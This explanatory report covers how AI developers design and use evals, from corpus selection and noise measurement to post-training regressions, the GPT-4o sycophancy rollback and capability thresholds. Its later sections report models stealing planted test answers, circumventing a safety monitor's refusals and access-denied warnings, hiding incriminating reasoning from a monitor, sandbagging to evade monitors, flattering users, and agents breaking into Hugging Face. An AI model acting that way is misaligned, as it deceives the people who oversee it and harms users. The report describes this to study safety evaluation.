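To find out how often this method works, somebody has to train the larger models on the losing corpora too. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 corpora. Some were well-known web collections, and others were variants with the code removed, with a stricter quality filter, or with two collections mixed in different proportions. For each corpus, the team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (another word for weights), with three random seeds, which determine the starting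 weights and the order of the text. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours, or $1.6 million at the same price, even though the reruns of the smaller models with different seeds stopped early.

The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. In each pair, the better corpus is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers then checked how often smaller models pick the same winner:

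decision accuracy = pairs in which the small models pick the right corpus ÷ all pairs

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 pairs right, or roughly 240, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, and every model here had 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. A 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% as much compute to train as the 1-billion-parameter one.

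Some of the 60 mistakes may not matter much, because two corpora can be almost equally good. Even at the largest size, scores for some corpora had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds on most of the benchmarks, so it is uncertain which corpus in a close pair is better.

A more elaborate method is to train several sizes on each corpus, fit a curve and extend it to the target size. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. The version in *DataDecide* first predicts the loss *L* from the compute *C*:

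*L* = *A* ÷ *C*^α + *E*

Here *A*, α and *E* are numbers that the researchers fit separately for each corpus, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. An S-shaped curve then converts loss into accuracy. In principle, this method can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot do. But Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none gave better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. They did often see corpora overtake one another, so a better method of extrapolation might still outperform the ranking.

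The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave good predictions with tiny models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave predictions barely better than chance until they came from partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

All of this evidence stops at 1 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and nobody has published a similar test at their scale.

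### Why probabilities move before accuracy

Suppose a small model assigns a 4% probability to the right answer to a question and 20% to the most likely wrong answer. A somewhat larger model assigns them 12% and 20%. The probability of the right answer has tripled, but both models get the question wrong, so accuracy won't rise until the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one.

The effect is stronger for long answers. Say a program is 100 tokens long and the model must get every token right:

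| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole program |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |

Going from 90% to 95% halves the model's error on each token, but on a test that runs the finished program, the score stays near zero. (Real tests accept many different programs, so the true numbers are less extreme.)

A small model's probabilities can serve as a proxy metric, a measurement that takes little compute and predicts a large model's result. When Magnusson and colleagues replaced the small models' accuracy with the average probability they gave the correct answer, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large model's compute, the amount needed to fully train a model with 10 million parameters. These benchmarks included MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a passage) and two sets of programming problems, MBPP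 and HumanEval. The small models' accuracy had predicted the large model's results on the programming problems little better than chance.

Adding up the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well as using the probability of the right answer alone. Measures that reward a model for preferring the right answer to the wrong ones did no better than accuracy at small sizes. So the proxy may mostly detect whether a corpus contains text that resembles the benchmark, rather than whether the tiny models already know some of the answers. This is useful for choosing a corpus, but it isn't the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Closer to the target size, accuracy became the better predictor again.

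The proxy also failed on two mathematics benchmarks, where its predictions of the large models' accuracy were correct at a rate close to chance. That rate rose above 80% only when the researchers scored the large models, too, by the probability they assigned to the reference solution. A developer who wants a model that solves problems would still need a reason to think that a higher probability for the reference solution leads to more solved problems.

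### Signal and noise

A developer can't run an experiment as large as *DataDecide* for every new benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to tell whether a benchmark is useful for such decisions. They define two quantities:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) ÷ average score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints ÷ their average score

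The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar compute, and the noise comes from checkpoints near the end of a single run. These checkpoints often score differently even though they have had almost the same training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model, the score on ARC Challenge, a harder version of ARC Easy, varied over a range of 1.7 points.

Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 40% on a benchmark, with an average of 35%, and late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the same average. The signal is the range of the models' scores divided by the average, 10/35, or 0.29. The noise is the standard deviation divided by the average, 0.5/35, or 0.014. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 20. If the models scored between 34% and 36% instead, the ratio would be 4, and their ranking would be much less reliable.

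The ratio of signal to noise predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy with an R² of 0.626, which means that it accounted for about 63% of the variation in accuracy between benchmarks. Signal or noise alone predicted little of it. Measuring noise between checkpoints requires no extra training, because developers save checkpoints anyway. To check that this measure also reflects other sources of randomness, the researchers trained 20 more models that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their data. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were mostly noisy between these models too.

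This noise is different from the standard error of a score, which depends on how many tasks an eval has. BoolQ has plenty of questions and a small standard error, but models in training tend to swing between favouring "yes" and "no", and more questions wouldn't fix that. Some benchmarks even had a higher signal-to-noise ratio with a tenth of their questions.

One of the three remedies Heineman and colleagues tested was to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and keeping six parts of AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, raised it by 5. The noisy subjects were often badly made. Of 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a developer who tests only 16 subjects doesn't measure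 how the model performs on the rest.

Another remedy was to average the scores of several late checkpoints instead of using only the last one. This raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the 30-benchmark average. On most single benchmarks it rose by less than a point, and on a few it fell slightly. Averaging may still be worthwhile because it requires only some extra evals.

The largest gains came from changing the score to bits per byte:

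bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

An English letter takes one byte, so "Mercury" is seven bytes long. If a model gives it a probability of 1/128, the answer takes seven bits to encode, and the score is 1.0 bit per byte. Lower scores are better. In the table, results from models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of models with 1 billion.

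| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

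The result for MATH seems to contradict *DataDecide*, where mathematics stayed unpredictable. The results probably differ because *Signal and Noise* measures decision accuracy using the same score for the small and large models. The 90% then means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, not how many problems the large ones solve. *DataDecide* found the same when it changed the target.

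### How the Olmo 3 team chose its evals

Both studies came mainly from the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that makes the Olmo models, and its staff turned the results into a procedure for Olmo 3. They began by grouping benchmarks, because a developer who adds better code to a corpus wants to know whether the model got better at coding overall, not just on one test. The team collected 23,000 scores from 70 open models, grouped the benchmarks that ranked the models in a similar order, and then moved a few between groups by hand. They ended up with six groups, including mathematics, code and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

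The team next plotted scores against training compute for the 70 models and for 25 small ones from the Olmo 2 project. This scaling analysis shows how much compute a model needs before it scores above chance on a benchmark, and when scores stop rising because the benchmark is saturated. The team then made two suites. The easy suite, for models with less than about 1 billion parameters, measures bits per byte on the reference answers. The main suite, for the final run and the later stages of training, uses ordinary scores.

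The team also measured noise, using the last 50 checkpoints of an older 13B model and ten outside models trained with similar compute. It removed BoolQ and replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full benchmark where one was available. CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output, measures something useful, but its noise would have dominated the average for code, so the team reported it separately.

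The finished collection has 43 tasks, more than four times as many as Olmo 2 had. The team set aside four other benchmarks and didn't run them on Olmo 3 until its release. The 32B model beat its predecessor on all four, for example by 21.8% to 8.2% on a programming test called LBPP, so the improvement extended beyond the benchmarks that had guided the work. It led Marin 32B, another fully open model, by 12.6 points on the mathematics group but by only 2.9 on the held-out mathematics test. A natural explanation is that the team's choices favoured the benchmarks it was watching, but the two tests have different scales, so the smaller lead doesn't prove this.

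Small tests also guided midtraining, a shorter stage in which the model trains on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. To test a dataset, the team usually continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared that model with one trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text. The comparison separated the dataset's effect from gains that any extra training would have produced. The team considered 25 sources of mathematics in 80 such runs and kept only a handful. It used one of the five parts of a synthetic dataset from Nemotron and rejected the other four because they did worse than ordinary text.

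A dataset that helps on its own may not help when combined with others, so the team also tested combinations in five rounds of full 100-billion-token training runs. It then briefly fine-tuned the resulting models to see whether the gains remained after post-training.

### Setting the mix with a regression

A corpus has many ingredients, and a developer has to decide how much of each to use. Consider only two, web pages and code, and an eval suite with one knowledge test and one coding test. The developer trains four small models with different shares of code and measures bits per byte. These numbers are invented:

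| Share of code | Knowledge test | Coding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 0.925 | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.960 | 0.700 | 0.830 |
| 40% | 1.060 | 0.600 | 0.830 |

More code helps with coding and hurts knowledge. The developer uses regression to fit a curve to each test. With *x* as the share of code, these curves match the table exactly:

knowledge = 0.90 + 0.2*x* + 0.5*x*²

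coding = 1.00 − 2*x* + 2.5*x*²

average = 0.95 − 0.9*x* + 1.5*x*²

The average is lowest where *x* = 0.9 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.30. The model predicts 0.815 for a mix with 30% code, which is better than any mix the developer trained.

The developer may not have enough code for this mix. Suppose the large run needs 1,000 billion tokens and the developer has 50 billion tokens of code. If training on the same text more than four times stops being useful, code can fill at most 200 billion tokens, so the best available mix is 20% code.

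The best share of code also depends on how the developer weights the evals. If the developer counts the knowledge test twice, the best share falls from 30% to about 23%.

Olmo 3's developers did this with dozens of ingredients, including 24 topics of web text. They trained models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. They used about five models per ingredient, so 24 topics would need about 120 models. They chose the mixes at random around the natural proportions, fitted a separate regression for each task, and searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average. They allowed at most about four to seven repeats of any ingredient. In the final corpus, code appears about three times and one collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times.

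New data kept arriving during the project, so the team froze the best existing mix, treated it as a single ingredient and searched only for how much new data to add. This let them include the academic PDFs, which were ready late in the project, without repeating the earlier experiments.

For web text, the chosen mix had much more science, mathematics and software than the natural one. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved the average across 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte. Results got worse on 13 of those tasks, none by more than 0.035. When the team optimised for question answering, mathematics or code alone, each produced a different mix, so the choice of evals partly determines what data the model is trained on. The team trained only one 32B model on one mix, so nobody knows whether another mix would have been better at that size.

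### Loss as an eval

Developers can apply the same kind of measurement to ordinary text by keeping some of it out of training and measuring each model's loss on it. This held-out loss requires no questions or graders, and it improves smoothly even in models that would score at chance on most benchmarks.

Comparing two developers' losses is difficult, partly because their models may split text into tokens differently. Say a text of 4,000 bytes becomes 1,000 tokens for one model, with a loss of 0.90 nats per token, and 900 tokens for another, with a loss of 1.00. The first model looks better, but the total loss is 900 nats for both, so they predict the text equally well. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.225 nats (0.32 bits) per byte. This doesn't help if the developers measure loss on different texts.

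Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's models avoid some of these problems because every model faced the same sample of code. For METR, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year, in relative terms, and now grows by about 17%.

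The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report with a human editor, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

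A less dramatic explanation for the steep line is that OpenAI may have been catching up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Data from Anthropic fit this explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

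Indexes that combine many benchmarks show no matching change in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

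This limitation matters less to someone running a pretraining project, because reinforcement learning comes later. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can use it to compare two designs, check that a run is on course, and predict a larger model's performance from smaller ones. But loss on OpenAI's code measures only how well a model predicts that kind of code. An average over all tokens also includes many easy ones, so the Olmo 3 team added a version that counts only hard-to-learn tokens in records of real chatbot conversations.

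A developer also cannot tell from a given loss which abilities will appear. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss curve. This is a problem for Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and pause at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic sees another problem. As Lorica explains, a laboratory that had reached the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which could make its models more capable without changing their pretraining loss.

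## How do evals guide post-training and release?

A pretraining team gets a few big runs a year, while a post-training team can change its model almost continuously, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. At a large laboratory, several teams work on the same model at once. One might add coding tasks to reinforcement learning while another writes demonstrations of a friendlier tone and a third adjusts the reward. Each team trains its own version and runs evals on it. The laboratory then combines the changes that helped, either by retraining with all of them or by merging the versions' weights, often by averaging. In Mechanize's discussion, Ege Erdil says that this gives a laboratory a slightly different checkpoint every day.

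Each candidate has to go through the prioritised suite, which Lambert puts at about 50 evals. His earlier post mentions hundreds of target evals at the leading laboratories, so the 50 are presumably the ones the laboratories use to settle most arguments.

The best public figures come from Tülu 3, an open post-training project that Lambert worked on at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints on about ten target evals between mid-July and 21 November 2024, or roughly eight checkpoints a day. Some checkpoints were competitors' models, but most were experiments. At least 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which usually took less than a day to train. The team trained the 405-billion-parameter version only a handful of times.

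When a change lowers scores on some evals, it makes more sense for a laboratory to rerun those evals and then decide whether the gains are worth the remaining losses than to reject the change automatically. Suppose a laboratory ran 50 independent evals and rejected a change whenever at least one showed a statistically significant drop. At the usual threshold, each eval has a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, so the laboratory would reject a change that had no effect 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%, of the time.

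Changes that were tested separately can interact, so the team has to test the merged model as if it were new. The team can't train every combination, because ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

### Finding a regression that the average hides

Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) is free software for this kind of work. It reports each score with a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that the eval can reliably tell from noise. It also lines up two checkpoints' answers to the same questions. The following invented example shows why that matters:

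| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks that ask for an answer in JSON, a data format | 19 passed | 3 passed |
| 480 other tasks | 331 passed | 351 passed |
| All 500 tasks | 70.0% | 70.8% |

The overall score rose slightly, so a team that looked only at the average might keep the change. But the new checkpoint would be almost useless to any customer whose software reads the model's answers as JSON.

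This group probably didn't get worse by luck, although anyone who sorts the tasks in enough different ways will eventually find a group that did. If the net loss came from 16 tasks, each equally likely to improve or get worse, all 16 would get worse only about once in 65,000 times. The team can test this by writing 50 new JSON tasks and running both checkpoints on them.

### From a low score to new training data

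Next, someone reads the failed transcripts. The cause could be in the grader, the harness or the model, and each needs a different repair:

| What the transcripts show | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON with harmless extra spaces, marked wrong | Grader | Correct the grader and regrade the saved answers |
| Good answers cut off halfway | Harness | Raise the output limit and rerun the tasks |
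| "Happy to help!" before the JSON, which breaks it | Model | Change the training |

With olmo-eval, a team can rerun the same tasks in another harness without rewriting them, which helps separate the second cause from the third.

If the model is at fault, the new demonstrations of a friendlier tone are a likely cause. To check, the team runs an ablation, training the model again without them. If the JSON score recovers, the team could drop the demonstrations, but it would lose the friendlier tone. It could instead commission a few hundred demonstrations of clean JSON, or RL tasks that give no reward for an answer a program can't read. It would then train with and without the new data and retest on the new JSON tasks, on other formats such as XML, and on tone. A gain on only the original 20 tasks would be poor evidence that the fix worked.

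Real causes can be just as mundane. Lambert says that training on two mathematics datasets with different answer formats can give a worse score than training on either alone, and the lower score could easily look like a weakness in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, the medical eval, because it had misconfigured the test.

Few developers publish the whole path from a bad result to a change in training. DeepSeek's experiment with a reward for keeping to one language is an exception. *How2Everything* (2026) documents the diagnostic step for one capability, writing step-by-step instructions, by reporting the Olmo models' scores at each stage of training. The 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 scored 1.6 at the end of pretraining, 6.4 after midtraining and 6.0 after post-training. A developer who wanted better instructions from this model would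 therefore look at the midtraining data first. The small drop after post-training may be noise, but the answers also became about a fifth shorter, so it would be worth checking whether they left out steps.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an eval that tests whether a model will steal the answer to a problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI took the hardest of these problems and planted a second copy of the answer in the software around the test, where a model could steal it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, seriously tried to steal it in more than half of its trials.

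OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to imitate this test. It made broader changes, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, which penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. It then tested Astra on the planted answers and on two evals that it built after Astra's training had finished:

| Behaviour, at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
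|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning, such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |

The two later evals didn't exist when Astra was trained, so it can't have learned their answers in training. Its results on them are therefore good evidence that the improvement carried over to new situations. They don't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI published no ablation.

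OpenAI also had Astra redo more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work, and a monitor flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour as it did for Sol. This result is less convincing because the monitor judges a model by its written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. A LessWrong critique of the system card argues that some of Astra's "better aligned" behaviours may be warning signs.

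### Development and unseen evals

A team that picks the best of 1,000 checkpoints by score needs a separate check on the one it chose. *Tulu 3* (2024) split its evals into a development suite, which the team used to choose data, algorithms and settings, and an unseen suite, whose scores the team didn't look at during development. Both suites covered the same skills, except that the unseen one had no safety eval. If a model improved at mathematics only on the development suite, the team would know it had probably fitted its decisions to those particular tests.

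Later open projects also held out some evals. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its team didn't run the held-out evals before release, and that the gains on the development evals mostly carried over to them. It notes that other developers may have used those evals during development, which would make their models look better by comparison. It asks all developers to declare which evals they used for decisions and which they held out. For *Olmo 3*, the team matched each of its four held-out benchmarks to a broad ability it was trying to improve, such as mathematics or code.

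Lambert says none of the commercial laboratories disclose this split. It also can't be guessed from a benchmark's name, because one developer may train on data from a benchmark that another keeps as an unseen test. The mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, for example, come with good training questions, and a laboratory that doesn't use their scores has little reason not to train on those questions.

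### AI agents that work to evals

Once a failure has a good eval, an AI agent can run much of the cycle. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and inventing facts. The models they tried to repair were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

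For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitor then checked the agent's code. The agent could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU before a separate program scored it. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

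They tried to raise their score on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks, its geometric mean is about 22%, while the ordinary average is about 35%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

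To test whether the gains carried over, the researchers used a further benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen one. For an independent test, they used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original model for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked to a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

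The comparison with people is weaker. The researchers paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. These participants contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, which is less than the $1,200 cost of one person's eight hours.

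A better-controlled experiment compared 30 runs in which an agent started from a human idea with 30 in which it chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas didn't help, at least for these failures.

The researchers also tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint reached 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 had used that audit as its target, the 65% probably overstates somewhat how well its method works. All these results also depend on already having a good eval of the failure.

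### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, a failure its launch evals didn't cover. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

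The combined model then went through the usual review. Results were generally good on the offline evals, which OpenAI runs on fixed tasks before release, including those on behaviour. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but it had no launch eval for sycophancy.

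A few testers had vague misgivings about a GPT‑4o update that had good scores, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update, mainly because users had liked the model. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

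Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evals and A/B tests over its testers. That is fair, but the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. It also notes that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off might release very few.

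The A/B test was also badly suited to catching this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to training. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test based on them counts the flattery as an improvement.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evals to its launch process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. Previously, the safety evals that could block a launch had focused on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used hallucination and deception evals mostly to track progress. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try new models early, and announce even small updates.

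OpenAI has since built evals of how closely its models follow its published description of good behaviour, including tone and personality. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Another method, deployment simulation, gives a new model the beginnings of real conversations and measures how often it misbehaves, to predict how often it will do so after release. OpenAI found the predictions surprisingly accurate even with public conversations two to three years old. The method uses real situations, but a grader still has to recognise flattery when it occurs.

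### Evals as thresholds for safeguards

For the most dangerous capabilities, evals help developers decide both whether a model is ready for release and what protections it needs. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

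In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It therefore kept its existing biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. In June, Anthropic had already called the same decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

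A single pass mark works badly when the evidence is this ambiguous. In February, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules behind these decisions. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of the company's system cards, the new version relies less on a yes-or-no threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This allows more careful judgement but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a company has broken its own rule. They can still check whether it kept its procedural promises. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company did not explain in time, as the policy required, how Claude Mythos Preview changed the company's earlier risk assessment.

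OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6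 Sol, and it also found and exploited two unreported flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more attempts at misuse, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions.

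### Could the tests miss a sudden step?

A threshold protects people only if someone runs the test before the model can do harm. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible because the company had underestimated what it could do.

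Laboratories usually leave a margin by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level. Suppose a laboratory tests its models once a month and needs another month to prepare safeguards. The margin has to cover at least two months of progress, and a two-month margin would last only one month if progress doubled in speed. A single jump in capability larger than the margin would defeat the plan, and such a jump may be hard to forecast from earlier models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that on a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's own researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%, but an unreleased model then reached 62.8%. He also complains that the company's risk reports are up to a month out of date when published, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier.

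More frequent testing reduces the problem. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated evals that can keep up with faster releases, along with slower expert studies to check that those evals measure the right things. OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. A model of Astra's class must now pass alignment evals before staff can use it widely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

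None of this helps if a model deliberately does badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could evade the company's monitors. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra does this without being asked, but a low score from a model that can hide its ability is weaker evidence of safety than one from a model that can't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) therefore combines fixed evals with monitoring, deployment simulation and audits in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

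## What happens when developers optimise for an eval?

Hill-climbing means changing a model repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise an eval score. The score nearly always goes up, and part of the rise usually reflects real improvement. The rest can come from luck in choosing among noisy scores, test questions that leaked into the training data, practice on tasks that resemble the test, or weaknesses in the grader. Each cause needs a different remedy, and some don't involve anyone behaving badly, though people often call all of them "gaming the benchmark".

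### Choosing the luckiest score

Suppose a laboratory has 20 checkpoints that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 70%, and the eval's standard error is 1 point. The laboratory picks the checkpoint with the highest score. On average that checkpoint scores about 71.9%, although it is no better than the others. This is selection bias, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates and in proportion to the noise:

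| Equally good checkpoints | Average best score with 1 point of noise | Average best score with 3 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| 20 | 71.9% | 75.6% |
| 100 | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 73.2% | 79.7% |

Real checkpoints differ in their true pass rates. If those rates also have a standard deviation of 1 point across the 20 checkpoints, the best score will be about 2.6 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be luck. The laboratory is still right to pick the top scorer, but it shouldn't report the score it used to make that choice. Rerunning the checkpoint on the same tasks removes the luck from run noise, but removing the luck from task noise requires new tasks.

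### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they chose. It counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 versions then published one that ranked second.

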